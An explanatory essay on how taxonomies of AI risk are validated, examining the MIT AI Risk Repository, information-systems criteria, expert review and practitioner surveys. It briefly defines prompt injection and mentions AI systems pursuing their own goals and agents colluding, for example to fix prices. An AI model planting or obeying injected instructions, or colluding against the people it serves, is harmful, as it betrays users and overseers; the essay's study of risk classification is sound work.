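# How taxonomies of AI risk and vulnerability are validated, and what expert agreement proves

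## What a taxonomy of AI risk claims, and what would count as validating it

A taxonomy is a set of defined categories, often arranged in levels, with rules for assigning cases to them. Over the past decade, researchers, companies and public bodies have published many taxonomies of what can go wrong with artificial intelligence. Some classify risks, which are possible harms considered with their likelihood and severity. Others classify vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in a system that an attacker or an accident can turn into harm.

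The MIT AI Risk Repository, a prominent taxonomy, sorts risks collected from earlier publications into seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, puts the number of risks at more than 1,700. The security non-profit OWASP publishes a Top 10 list of vulnerabilities in applications that run on language models. One entry is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the techniques attackers use against AI systems. ATLAS extends MITRE's older catalogue, ATT&CK, which Pöhn and Hommel (2024), in *Towards an Improved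 Taxonomy of Attacks related to Digital Identities*, describe as a list of attack methods arranged by the stages of an intrusion.

People use these lists to decide which risks to look for. A company's risk team goes through the categories before a release and checks which apply. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) suggests that security teams also use the categories to plan red-team exercises (staged attacks on their own systems), choose which content to filter, and decide where to spend money first. Auditors and regulators can turn the categories into checklists, and researchers turn them into survey questions and labels for incidents (recorded events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm). In all these uses, a harm that is missing from the list is likely to be overlooked.

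Validating a taxonomy here means gathering evidence for a stated claim about it. A common kind of evidence is endorsement, an expert's statement that the taxonomy is clear, complete or useful. Endorsement may show that the taxonomy is complete or useful, or only that it looks familiar to people in the field. Which of these it shows depends first on the claim being validated.

### Five claims

The authors of a taxonomy may claim any of the following.

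- Completeness: every relevant case has a suitable category. The word "suitable" rules out the easy route of a catch-all category, one so broad, or simply labelled "other", that almost any case fits it.
- Distinct categories: the boundaries are clear enough that a case has one proper place.
- Reliability: different people, or the same person twice, put the same case in the same category.
- Usefulness: people do a stated task better with the taxonomy than without it.
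- Anticipation: categories fixed today will suit the cases that turn up later. Strictly this is part of completeness, but it needs separate evidence, since nobody can examine a case that has not happened.

Some of these claims can be true of a taxonomy while others are false. For example, a scheme could sort AI incidents by the first letter of the system's name, with A to M in one category and N to Z in the other. Every incident would fit exactly one category, any two clerks would agree on which, and next year's incidents would fit as well as last year's. But the scheme would be worthless to an auditor. It would lack validity, meaning that its categories would not capture the distinctions anyone wanted to capture. The OWASP list, by contrast, can hardly be complete with only ten entries, but it may still help a developer who has one afternoon to check an application.

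In a milder, more realistic case of this problem, a chatbot states the wrong dose of a medicine, and a user takes it and falls ill. In the MIT scheme, this could count as misinformation, human-computer interaction (the user relied on the system too much), or a failure of the AI system. The scheme covers the incident, which counts in favour of completeness. But the three plausible classifications count against the categories being distinct, and two coders may well disagree unless the coding rules settle which one applies.

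### Criteria from information systems research

The criteria that taxonomy designers cite most often come from information systems, the field that studies how organisations use computing. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, surveyed 73 papers that proposed taxonomies and judged that 24 of them had simply relied on intuition. The method they offered instead defines a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, each with at least two characteristics, in which every object has exactly one characteristic in each dimension. The characteristics in a dimension are therefore collectively exhaustive (every object has at least one) and mutually exclusive (no object has more than one). Under this definition, the seven MIT domains would be seven characteristics of a single dimension, and the chatbot case would be hard to place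 in exactly one of them.

The method is a loop. The designers state the taxonomy's purpose and the overarching property from which all its characteristics must follow. They then either group real cases by what they have in common, or start from concepts and look for cases to match. After each round they check a set of ending conditions to see whether they can stop. Eight of these are objective:

- the designers have examined all the objects, or a representative sample;
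- they merged or split no object in the last round;
- at least one object falls under every characteristic of every dimension;
- they added no dimension or characteristic in the last round;
- they merged or split no dimension or characteristic in the last round;
- no dimension duplicates another;
- no characteristic duplicates another within its dimension;
- no combination of characteristics appears twice.

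Five more criteria are subjective. The taxonomy should be concise (few enough dimensions to handle), robust (enough dimensions to tell objects apart), comprehensive, extendible and explanatory (readers can learn something about an object's nature from its place in the taxonomy).

Nickerson and colleagues demonstrate the loop on mobile phone applications. From voice calls, messaging and mobile television, they derive two dimensions: whether the user interacts in real time, and whether information flows one way or both. Because both dimensions are new and other applications remain unexamined, they have to repeat the loop, this time with five more applications.

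Most of these conditions describe the designers' own progress. A last round without changes means that the designers saw no reason to change the taxonomy based on the cases they examined, which can happen even if the sample lacks some kind of harm altogether. The rule about empty characteristics is a particular problem for AI risk, because it requires designers to find an object for every characteristic or delete it. Read strictly, the rule would remove any category for a harm that has not yet occurred, and such harms are a large part of what people want an AI risk taxonomy for. None of the thirteen conditions requires a second person to classify anything, so a taxonomy can meet them all with its reliability unknown.

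Nickerson and colleagues regard the five subjective attributes as necessary but not sufficient for a taxonomy to be useful. The only sufficient condition they offer is that other people use the taxonomy, which they call tautological. Adoption is also a weaker test of usefulness than it seems, since people may adopt a taxonomy because a regulator cites it or because others already use it.

A decade later, *A compendium and evaluation of taxonomy quality attributes* (Unterkalmsteiner and Abdeen, 2023) reviewed 324 publications to find out what researchers mean when they call a taxonomy good. One earlier review had listed 43 attributes, many of them the same idea under different names. Unterkalmsteiner and Abdeen reduced these to seven and attached measurements to each.

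| Attribute | Meaning | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | All known objects in the domain have a place | Count the objects that fit nowhere |
| Robustness | The categories tell different objects apart | Count misclassified objects |
| Conciseness | There are no more categories than necessary | Count the categories that stay empty |
| Extensibility | People can add, change or remove categories | Read the documented procedure for changes |
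| Explanatory power | An object's properties give its place, and its place gives its properties | Time users on a task and count correct answers |
| Mutual exclusiveness | An object has one place in each dimension | Count objects with several places |
| Reliability | Classification is consistent | Compare two coders, or one coder on two occasions |

Usefulness was among the attributes authors reported most often, but Unterkalmsteiner and Abdeen dropped it because almost no study had measured it objectively. Authors had mostly classified some sample data or asked experts. The remaining attributes also leave out anticipating new risks, because comprehensiveness covers only "known objects". Extensibility is a poor substitute because it only makes a taxonomy easier to amend after an unforeseen risk appears.

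Expert review has a very small role in this scheme. It is one yes-or-no question under comprehensiveness (have external experts evaluated the taxonomy?), next to questions about the variety of sources, creators' backgrounds and methods of analysis. All four questions concern how the designers worked, so the answers can make completeness more believable but don't test it.

The two researchers tried their scheme on six existing taxonomies, using only measurements they could take from each taxonomy and its documentation. They left reliability blank because measuring it meant applying the taxonomies to real objects, which would have taken too many resources. One of their comparisons, between two cybersecurity taxonomies, still suggests that a taxonomy evaluated by experts is not necessarily more robust. External experts had evaluated a European taxonomy but not one by Mahaini and two co-authors,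 yet the European taxonomy scored 0.31 for robustness and the other scored 0.57, where 1 is best. A program computes this score by measuring how close in meaning the terms in each lowest-level group are. It counts an outside term as an intruder if that term is closer to any member of the group than the group's two least similar terms are to each other.

One pair of taxonomies is weak evidence about expert review in general, and the score has its own faults. One of the groups it penalised most heavily was a list of economic sectors (chemical, defence, energy, health and so on), which is a sensible list of unlike things. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Taxonomies*, found another fault. When they moved a whole branch of a toy taxonomy to a wrong parent, the score did not change, because it uses only the lowest level. They proposed two alternatives.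 One compares how close categories are in meaning with how close they are in the tree. The other uses a language model to judge whether each category is a kind of its parent, which would catch "bread" under "beverage". They tested both by deliberately damaging five taxonomies, and the scores tracked the damage well. These checks take few resources and need no experts, but they assess only the categories already in the taxonomy, so they cannot find one that is missing.

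### How authors evaluate taxonomies in practice

*Because Your Taxonomy Is Worth It* (Szopinski, Schoormann and Kundisch, 2019) reviewed 306 information systems articles and found that they rarely evaluated their taxonomies and used inconsistent methods when they did. Szopinski, Schoormann and Kundisch (2020) then examined evaluation criteria in a sample of 446 articles, with much the same result. *Taxonomy Research in Information Systems* (Oberländer, Lösser and Rau, 2019) reported that articles often left unclear how their taxonomies had been developed.

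*An Update for Taxonomy Designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed counts. Of the 164 articles it covers, 56 (34%) evaluated a taxonomy. The most common method was illustrating the taxonomy with real-world objects (58%), while expert interviews made up 9%. The articles used 41 criteria, most often usefulness (59%), comprehensiveness (47%) and applicability (39%), and two-thirds of the criteria appeared in three articles or fewer. Among the 160 articles that built a taxonomy, 77% followed the method of Nickerson and colleagues, but only 48% reported their ending conditions transparently and 37% made clear whether their categories were meant to be exhaustive.

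That last figure is perhaps the most informative, because readers cannot check a claim of completeness that a paper neither makes nor disclaims. Illustration is also weak evidence, because the designers usually choose the objects, and a few cases that fit show only that the taxonomy can be applied to something. All these figures cover information systems as a whole, the field that supplies the criteria, so they show what is normal there but give no rate for AI risk taxonomies.

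Kundisch and colleagues also distinguish checks during development, such as ending conditions, from evaluation of the finished taxonomy. Eckert and Kautz (2026) follow this distinction in *How Students (Mis)understand Conditionals and Loops*, which presents a taxonomy of beginners' programming errors. They list their ending conditions and plan to test later, as a separate step, how well researchers who did not help design the taxonomy can use it to classify students' exam answers.

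### A taxonomy judged by its own author

Zhang's taxonomy, written as a master's project, shows how much the ending conditions can contribute to an AI taxonomy. It concerns open-weight models. Anyone can download the trained parameters of these models, so a developer cannot recall them and should test before release whether they would help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems. The result depends heavily on who the attacker is. Zhang describes possible attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. Operational infrastructure has four tiers and the others have five each, which makes 29 tiers and 12,500 possible profiles. For instance, a radicalised graduate student working alone in a university laboratory has considerable domain knowledge, months to work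 and less than $1,000.

Zhang then checks all eight objective and five subjective conditions and finds every one satisfied. Some of these answers are easy to confirm. The six attributes fall within the range of seven plus or minus two that Nickerson and colleagues suggest for conciseness. A new attribute could be added as a new row. No combination of tiers occurs twice, which is guaranteed in any grid of independent attributes.

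Zhang's other answers are less convincing. To show that a representative sample of objects has been examined, Zhang cites a review of the literature on weapons and cyber threats. That is a sample of publications, and the paper classifies only two complete profiles, both hypothetical. The tiers have some outside support (the financial ones draw on the known costs of past attacks, including a study of forty terrorist plots in Europe), but this helps justify where the boundaries were drawn and doesn't test the finished scheme. Zhang argues that the taxonomy is comprehensive because it covers the actors described in AI companies' safety policies and in the relevant literature. The attributes came from much of this same material, so a good fit is close to guaranteed. Zhang adds that the top and bottom tiers have no outer limit. This ensures that every actor has a place, but it makes the tiers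 somewhat less distinct. For example, the highest financial tier starts at $10 million and includes both a cult that spent about $69 million on nerve gas and a state that could spend a thousand times as much.

None of the self-assessment's conditions covers reliability, and the two worked profiles give some reason to doubt it. The graduate student has little experience with AI beyond ordinary consumer interfaces but receives the second tier of technical sophistication, which Zhang defines as running one's own copy of a model. The criminal group rents its infrastructure but receives the third infrastructure tier, which is for actors who own and operate theirs. A second rater applying the definitions could reasonably choose a lower tier in both cases. Having two or three other people fill in the same profiles would have quickly exposed this.

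Self-assessment is still useful because it lets others check the author's claims, which about half of the papers counted by Kundisch and colleagues do not allow. It can also settle questions that depend only on the taxonomy's written structure. It cannot show that the taxonomy covers actors missing from its sources, that different evaluators would apply it the same way, or that it would help them design better tests. Zhang argues plausibly that it would help with test design, since the two profiles call for different experiments, but no evaluator has tried using the taxonomy for this.

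Authors can more easily show that their taxonomy is better than others when they also choose the criteria. Chang and colleagues rate several security frameworks, including their own from Cisco, on seven dimensions, such as coverage of multiple agents, multiple kinds of media and the whole development lifecycle. Cisco's framework gets a "yes" on all seven and MITRE ATLAS on one. But several of these dimensions restate the Cisco framework's design principles, so the comparison mostly shows that the framework follows those principles.

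### Outside evidence

Besides consulting outside experts, authors can counter their own partiality by testing a taxonomy on cases they did not select. The main sources of such cases are AI incident databases, which are public collections of recorded events in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. The best known, the AI Incident Database, opened in 2020 and relies largely on news reports. People submit articles, and editors decide whether each event qualifies and group all reports of it under one number. Annotators can then label each incident with categories from one or more taxonomies, which lets researchers measure coverage, the share of a given set of cases that they can place in some category. Because the database depends on what journalists notice and people submit, it contains few slow or hidden harms, and it has none that have not yet happened.

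The table below pairs the main kinds of test with the claims they address. Kappa measures how much coders agree beyond what would be expected by chance.

| Kind of test | What researchers do | Claim it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Structural check | Inspect the categories for duplicates, overlaps and misplaced entries | Distinct categories |
| Synthesis of earlier taxonomies | Collect published categories and give each a place | Completeness, relative to what others have published |
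| Practitioner interviews and surveys | Ask people who work with AI whether the categories match their experience | Usefulness and completeness, as practitioners judge them |
| Experiment with missing categories | Remove categories and see whether experts notice | Whether an expert's endorsement can support a claim of completeness |
| Delphi panel | Question experts over several rounds, showing them the group's answers in between | Completeness and usefulness, as the panel judges them |
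| Agreement between coders | Have several people classify the same cases and calculate kappa | Reliability and, indirectly, distinct categories |
| Coverage of recorded incidents | Try to place every incident from a database | Completeness, for cases on record |
| Prediction | Fix the categories, then compare them with later cases | Anticipation |
| Trial of use | Give people the same task with and without the taxonomy | Usefulness |

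## Building a taxonomy from earlier taxonomies

Someone who wants a complete list of AI risks can start by combining published lists. The MIT AI Risk Repository is the largest project of this kind. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues report in *The AI risk repository* (*Patterns*, 2026) that it now holds 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies and frameworks. Its Domain Taxonomy sorts the risks into seven domains, now divided into 24 subdomains. Its Causal Taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes each risk, whether the risk is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment.

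Each "risk" in the database is an entry from an earlier framework. If twenty frameworks include privacy, the database counts it twenty times, so its 1,725 entries describe far fewer distinct risks.

### Best-fit framework synthesis

The team's method, best-fit framework synthesis, comes from health research, where reviewers often have to combine the findings of many interview studies. In *A worked example of "best fit" framework synthesis*, Carroll, Booth and Cooper (2011) used the method to review 20 papers on how adults felt about taking substances that might prevent bowel cancer. They labelled the papers' findings with 14 themes from an existing model, then added further themes to the model.

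The steps are as follows:

1. Collect the published frameworks on the subject.
2. Choose the one that best suits the purpose.
3. Code every item (here, every risk) against its categories.
4. Group the items that do not fit by what they have in common, and add or change categories to take them in.
5. Repeat until the remaining items fit.

*Using framework-based synthesis for conducting reviews of qualitative studies* (Dixon-Woods, 2011) recommends the method for urgent policy questions because starting from an existing framework saves time. But the starting framework also influences how reviewers see everything else, which step 4 is meant to correct. The review *Patients' experiences and perceived outcomes of manual therapy* kept this step so that its starting frameworks would "organize rather than constrain" the result. However, the step only works on items that the coder recognises as misfits,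 so if the coder forces an item into an existing category, the framework stays the same.

*"Best fit" framework synthesis* (Carroll, Booth and colleagues, 2013) later refined the method by adding a systematic way to find candidate theories and a step for testing the finished synthesis.

### Collecting the risks

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a preprint updated in April 2025, applies the method to AI. In April 2024, the team searched the Scopus database and seven preprint servers for English-language documents that combined terms for AI with "framework", "taxonomy" or "review" and with "risk", "harm" or "hazard". Together with documents found by other routes, the search produced 17,288 records. A machine-learning tool ranked the records by likely relevance, and two authors screened 7,945 of them, stopping when they seemed unlikely to find anything else relevant.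 They read 91 documents in full and kept 43: 21 from the search, 13 from following citations to and from included documents, and 9 from experts.

Before screening, the team picked four key papers that the search ought to find. The first version of the tool nearly missed one of them, ranking it several thousand places down. The second version put it among the first two records. This was a good check, but it could only show whether the tool missed papers the team already knew.

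The experts included the people who wrote the 43 documents. The team sent them the preliminary list and asked which relevant frameworks were missing. It has continued to ask, by email when it adds a document and informally at meetings. Between May 2024 and March 2025 it received 44 suggestions and accepted 22, which brought the total to 65 documents.

The team mostly asked experts for missing documents rather than missing risks, although a public form on its website invites both. An expert who had thought of a risk that no framework covered would have had no document to recommend. The consultation is therefore good evidence that the team found most of the well-known frameworks, but little evidence of whether those frameworks leave anything out.

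The rules for inclusion may also have kept new risks out of the taxonomy for longer. The team wanted broad classifications, so it excluded documents that dealt with only one category of risk, one industry or one country. But researchers often first describe a new kind of risk in a specialised paper, and the risk may take years to appear in general frameworks.

### From a starting framework to seven domains

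For the Causal Taxonomy, the team started from Yampolskiy's 2016 classification of the ways AI could become dangerous. They chose it because it was simple, comprehensive, well defined and the fifth most cited document in their set. For the Domain Taxonomy, they started from a 2022 taxonomy of language model risks by Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind. That taxonomy had one of the broadest sets of categories and, with its companion papers, was among the most cited.

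Choosing a framework by its citations makes sense if the aim is a shared vocabulary, because many readers will already know the terms. But citations are a poor guide to completeness, since they, like adoption, may just reflect fashion. And if a framework was chosen this way, experts who later find the repository's categories familiar may be recognising a framework they have used for years.

The starting framework is still easy to see in the result. Six of the seven domains descend from it:

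| Weidinger and colleagues | The repository | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | Discrimination and toxicity | Other kinds of toxic content |
| Information hazards | Privacy and security | Attacks on AI systems |
| Misinformation harms | Misinformation | Loss of a shared sense of reality |
| Malicious uses | Malicious actors and misuse | Weapons and mass harm |
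| Human-computer interaction harms | Human-computer interaction | Loss of human agency |
| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Competitive dynamics, governance failure |
| (none) | AI system safety, failures and limitations | The whole domain |

The team made these changes in three rounds. In the first, one author coded 100 risks. Among those that did not fit, the most common concerned unsafe or failing AI systems and attacks on them, so the team added the seventh domain. After another 100 risks, the team reworded categories that applied only to language models and expanded the taxonomy to include the welfare and rights of AI systems. The same author then coded the remaining 577 risks. After discussing the results, the team split one subdomain in two, separating AI systems that pursue their own goals from those that only have dangerous capabilities.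 The team then considered the taxonomy complete for the risks in its database, which does not mean it covers all AI risks.

One reviewer coded each risk, discussing it with the team where necessary. Since the second version of the repository, a single author has both extracted the risks from each new document and coded them, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024). The team measured agreement when it selected documents. Two authors agreed on 21 of 23 documents in a trial of the screening, and on all the full texts that both read. The team reports no such figure for coding risks, where agreement was probably harder to reach because the domains overlap. When a risk fitted several domains, the coder had to pick the most relevant one. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that relying on single reviewers leaves room for error and subjective bias.

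The team also sent the Causal Taxonomy to four experts and potential users. One objected that calling an AI system an "actor" confused agents with tools, so the team changed the word to "entity". Another suggested recording how likely and how severe each risk was, which the team left for future work. This suggestion is slight evidence that experts can notice when a taxonomy is missing something, at least when that is a whole dimension.

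### How well the risks fit

By March 2025, Slattery and colleagues had placed 1,409 of 1,612 risks (87%) in the Domain Taxonomy. The fit is to be expected for the first 777 risks, because the team had revised the categories until those risks fitted.

The later documents are a better test because the team had already settled on 23 subdomains when it coded them. The 22 documents added by March 2025 brought more than 800 further risks and led to one new subdomain. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) then added nine frameworks and about 200 risks in December 2025, and the public version, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, still has 24 subdomains. Two of the nine frameworks are especially useful here because they are based on recorded incidents. Li and colleagues classified 499 reported incidents involving generative AI, and Stanley and Lettie used 135 incidents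 involving chatbots. These results suggest that the categories are fairly stable.

However, a coder can avoid adding a category by stretching an old one. One of the later documents, by Coghlan and Parker, is about harm to animals, including deliberate harm. Slattery and colleagues' table of coverage lists it only under environmental harm, and it counts towards the 87% as a success. Their definition of the environmental harm subdomain mentions data centres' electricity use and the materials in AI hardware, but not animals. An auditor who used the definition as a checklist would probably not think of, say, an automated farming system that mistreats livestock.

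The Causal Taxonomy has a more obvious catch-all, because each of its three questions allows the answer "other" for anything ambiguous. Coders chose "other" for 20% of the risks on the question of who or what caused them, 25% on timing and 31% on intent. The team placed 86% of all risks in this taxonomy, but for many of them the placement shows only that the source was vague.

The reason a risk was left out determines whether it counts against a taxonomy's completeness. The Causal Taxonomy left out 135 risks that lacked enough information to code and 87 that did not meet the team's definition of a risk, and neither group counts against its completeness. Slattery and colleagues give only the total for the 203 risks missing from the Domain Taxonomy, so a reader can't tell how many were too vague to code and how many were clear risks with no suitable category.

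### The arrival of multi-agent risks

The one subdomain added since the first version shows how the repository comes to fill a gap. In December 2024 the repository had 23 subdomains, none of them for risks that arise when several AI systems interact. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a long report on these risks, came out in February 2025. The Cooperative AI Foundation, whose staff led the work, noted that most research and policy discussion was about single agents or less advanced systems. By April, the repository had a 24th subdomain called "multi-agent risks".

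The report describes three main ways that interactions between agents can go wrong. Agents may share a goal but fail to coordinate, they may come into conflict over different goals, or they may cooperate in unwanted ways, for example by fixing prices. Slattery and colleagues repeat one of its examples of failed coordination, in which driving models trained on American and Indian customs for giving way to emergency vehicles blocked the road in 77.5% of scenarios, although all were trying to clear a path. Each model might pass a safety test alone, so an auditor who tested them one at a time could easily miss the problem.

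Slattery and colleagues list their revisions in an appendix that ends with the third round of coding and does not mention the new subdomain on multi-agent risks. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, attributes the addition to recent research on how agents interact. The subdomain's description supports this, since it draws mainly on Hammond et al. Only three of the 65 documents (about 5%) covered multi-agent risks, and the April 2025 update added all three.

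This episode partly vindicates the team's method. An expert consultation identified the report, and the repository had a new category about two months after the report came out. Most fixed taxonomies would have done worse. But the consultation could only help once somebody had written about the risk. Until then, the repository lacked the category even though it had passed the team's own test of completeness, and none of the 56 frameworks included it. The team might also have excluded the report if it had strictly applied its rule against documents on a single category of risk.

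### Independent authors or shared ancestry

The argument for combining taxonomies is that each source covers too little on its own. In the March 2025 data, a typical document covered 8 of the 24 subdomains. The broadest, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis et al., 2024), covered 19. The *Patterns* abstract gives no newer coverage figures. Anyone relying on a single framework would have missed at least five subdomains, and usually most of them. When the repository first came out, Slattery told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that decision-makers who used incomplete overviews might "develop collective blind spots".

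A synthesis of 74 frameworks should miss very little if authors work independently, because some will include risks that others leave out. For example, if ten independent authors each have a one in three chance of listing a particular risk, all ten will leave it out less than 2% of the time.

But the real chances are much less even. Unfair discrimination appears in 63% of the documents and AI welfare in 3%. In the first version of the repository, AI welfare came from just one document, a 2016 conference paper by Meek and colleagues. The synthesis deserves credit for including a risk that almost everyone else had ignored. But if the search had missed that paper, the category would have had no source, which makes it more likely that the search did miss other risks.

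The more serious objection is that the authors did not work independently. They read, cite and copy one another, so a category that appears in forty frameworks may come from only three or four of them. In that case, the repetition reflects shared sources and adds almost no evidence for the category.

There is good evidence of at least some shared ancestry among the repository's sources:

- Literature reviews make up 27 of the 65 documents, and another 25 do not explain their method in any detail.
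- The team found 13 of its first 43 documents by following citations to or from others in the set.
- Four lead authors (Weidinger, Wirtz, Hendrycks and Bengio) account for nine of the 65 documents. Weidinger's 2021 and 2022 papers cover exactly the same 13 subdomains but count as two sources.
- Gipiškis and colleagues write that their catalogue encodes a significant part of what the literature already contained, so its unusual breadth is partly inherited.

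Borrowing is often the right choice. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) openly builds on guidance from the American standards agency NIST and the international standards body ISO, which makes the profile easier to use alongside both. A reviewer of fifty papers may also think hard about each category before keeping it. Unfair discrimination may appear in so many frameworks because it is a common harm that anyone studying AI would notice on their own. The figures show that the sources are related, but not how closely or which categories depend on borrowing.

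Researchers could check whether the source taxonomies are independent by tracing the citations between them and drawing up a family tree. They could then count how many separate branches contain each subdomain, instead of how many documents do. A category that appears in several branches that do not cite one another has much better support than one that first appears in Weidinger's work and then only in papers that cite it. Citations alone would not show which categories were copied, because authors can copy a paper without citing it or cite it for other reasons. Comparing definitions would help, since matching phrases or the same unusual grouping of harms would suggest copying. The repository's database already gives a quotation and page number for each risk, so much of the material is available.

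Researchers could test the synthesis itself in two further ways. They could repeat it from a different starting framework, preferably with coders who don't know the current categories. If the coders arrived at much the same subdomains, the choice of Weidinger's taxonomy would matter less. Researchers could also build the taxonomy from some branches of the family tree and count how many new categories the remaining branches require. This second test would be stricter than adding new documents as they appear, since a new document may be based on the old ones or even on the repository.

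Even with a favourable result, authors who have never met could still have overlooked the same risk because it has not happened yet or because it falls outside what their field studies. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the weaknesses of their sources make them more likely to have overlooked the same risks. Deciding how much weight to give related opinions is a general statistical problem that also arises with expert panels.

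The MIT AI Risk Initiative's website quotes Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, praising the repository's "current and comprehensive information". Bengio also led two of the reports from which the team extracted risks. This makes him a good judge of whether the repository represents those reports fairly, and his praise is evidence that a leading researcher finds it valuable. But he is less likely to notice a risk that he and his co-authors also left out.

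### Mappings between frameworks

Authors often support a new taxonomy with a mapping, a table that pairs its categories with those of an established framework. A company that has organised its controls around one list can use a mapping to report to a regulator that prefers another. MIT FutureTech's *MIT AI Risk Navigator* uses the repository's categories to connect several datasets, including recorded incidents, an expert panel's ratings of the risks, and laws.

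Matching the categories in two lists shows that people can translate between them, but not that either list is complete, because a risk missing from both won't appear in the comparison. For example, the MIT AI Risk Initiative maps laws and policies to the risks they address. Users can see which of the 24 subdomains little legislation covers, but they cannot use the mapping to find a risk that has no subdomain.

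Categories that appear to match can also differ in meaning. Slattery and colleagues point out that two frameworks may both list "privacy" but mean different harms by it. Categories that appear in only one list are usually more informative than matches, because each one shows either a gap in the other list or a difference in what the two lists are meant to cover.

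## Interviews and surveys of practitioners

Practitioners, meaning people who build, test, defend or audit AI systems, may have dealt with risks that appear in no published framework. A security team that stops an attack, for example, has little reason to write a paper about it. Researchers who develop taxonomies therefore interview practitioners. How much the researchers learn depends largely on whether they ask what practitioners have seen or only what practitioners think of a finished list.

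### Three ways to ask

In a typical interview study, researchers recruit people with relevant jobs, often through their own contacts. They present the taxonomy, explain its purpose, and ask whether the categories are clear, whether anything is missing and whether the interviewee would use it. They then group the answers into themes, reword a few definitions and report that practitioners found the taxonomy clear, complete or useful. Some also send a questionnaire with a five-point agreement scale so that they can report percentages.

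This design is quick, but it relies on interviewees noticing missing categories while looking at the ones provided. Researchers can test this by removing some categories and checking whether interviewees notice.

Alternatively, the interviewer can first ask what has gone wrong, or nearly gone wrong, with the AI systems the person works on, and show them the taxonomy only afterwards. The researchers then try to place each answer in the taxonomy. A failure that fits no category is evidence of a gap, even if the interviewee likes the taxonomy. This method also misses some failures, because people forget them or may not be free to discuss those of their employer.

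Researchers can also ask interviewees to classify a few cases while thinking aloud. Someone who calls all seven MIT domains clear might still hesitate over the chatbot that states the wrong dose of a medicine, and the interviewer would hear which domains they were torn between and why. This method is good for finding unclear definitions, but it reveals little about whether a taxonomy is complete if its authors chose the cases.

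### Support for an aim

For *A simple classification of AI incident trajectories*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) consulted 42 AI risk and safety professionals about a small scheme for classifying trends. The scheme is based on whether exposure to a type of harm is growing and whether the harm per exposure is growing. A trend is "escalating" if both are growing, "mitigating" if more people are exposed but each exposure does less harm, "concentrating" if fewer people are exposed but each exposure does more harm, and "receding" if neither is growing. The remaining category is "unclassifiable".

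The consultation ran from January to April 2026, with 31 video interviews and 11 written responses. Participants worked in nine sectors, including banking, government, consulting and academia. They received an overview of the research aims and answered questions about how they monitored AI risks and incidents, what they found hardest about staying informed, how useful they would find the proposed methods, and what they would need to apply the results. A questionnaire then went to 44 people, 29 of whom had taken part in the consultation.

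Of the 44 respondents, 41 said better methods for estimating the severity of incidents were needed or greatly needed, and 40 said the same of methods for tracking change over time. Nobody chose either of the two lowest ratings. After learning that one question takes an hour or two to evaluate, 35 said they would have time to use the methods, and 42 said they would use other people's results if they could trust them.

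This is good evidence of demand for better methods, but weaker evidence for the scheme, since someone can believe they are badly needed and still think this one is poor. Few people would refuse to use results they trusted, so the last question was very unlikely to produce an unfavorable result. Respondents were also predicting what they would do with a method, and such predictions are often too optimistic.

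Mengesha and colleagues analysed chatbots and self-harm using two sets of data. They classified the trend as escalating when using incident reports and an estimate of how many people seek emotional support from chatbots, but as mitigating when using estimates based on OpenAI's figures for conversations about suicide. The category can therefore depend on the choice of data. A trial in which analysts tried both might have exposed this problem that the questionnaire could not reveal.

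The questionnaire also needed more testing. Mengesha and colleagues write that respondents found it especially hard to know which risks were increasing. But in their table, where 1 means "very hard" and 5 means "very easy", 23 respondents chose 4 or 5 and 13 chose 1 or 2. The table may have the scale backwards, or some respondents may have read a high score on a question beginning "How hard" as meaning hard. A few trial interviews would probably have revealed the ambiguity.

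### Scoring each item

Researchers can avoid some of this vagueness by asking about each category separately. A common way to score the answers is the content validity ratio, which the psychologist C. H. Lawshe devised for choosing questions in job tests. Each expert says whether an item is essential. If n of N experts say it is, the ratio is

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2).

The ratio ranges from −1, when no expert calls the item essential, to 1, when all do, and is 0 when exactly half do. If 9 of 10 experts call "privacy" essential, the ratio is (9 − 5)/5 = 0.8.

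Pure chance is too easy a standard for judging expert agreement if experts tend to approve of anything plausible. If ten experts tossed coins to decide whether an item was essential, nine or more would say yes only about 1% of the time. If each instead had an 80% chance of saying yes whatever the item's merits, nine or more would do so 38% of the time.

The ratio also covers only the items on the list. If the list left out multi-agent risks, "privacy" and every other category with nine votes would still score 0.8. Omitting a category can even raise the average score. Suppose nine categories score 0.8 and a tenth scores 0 because only half the experts consider it essential. The average is 0.72, and deleting the tenth category raises it to 0.8. The deleted category could be a rare but catastrophic risk that only a few specialists understand.

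Item-by-item questions can still bring out criticism that general ones miss. *Auspex* (Crossman, Plummer and colleagues, 2025) evaluated an AI tool that lists the security threats to a computer system. The study tested the tool's output rather than a taxonomy, but its design allows a useful comparison. Eight security experts at JPMorgan Chase volunteered, and each had already analysed a real banking system by hand. The tool produced 28 to 35 threats for each system, and the expert who had analysed that system reviewed them.

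The experts agreed that the descriptions were clear, and mostly agreed that the tool improved their work. But when they went through the threats one by one, they judged 85 of the 246 (35%) to be false positives, meaning that the threats were not real or not possible. One expert made an unusually large share of the criticisms, apparently because that expert's system was a platform and the tool was mainly meant to analyse single applications.

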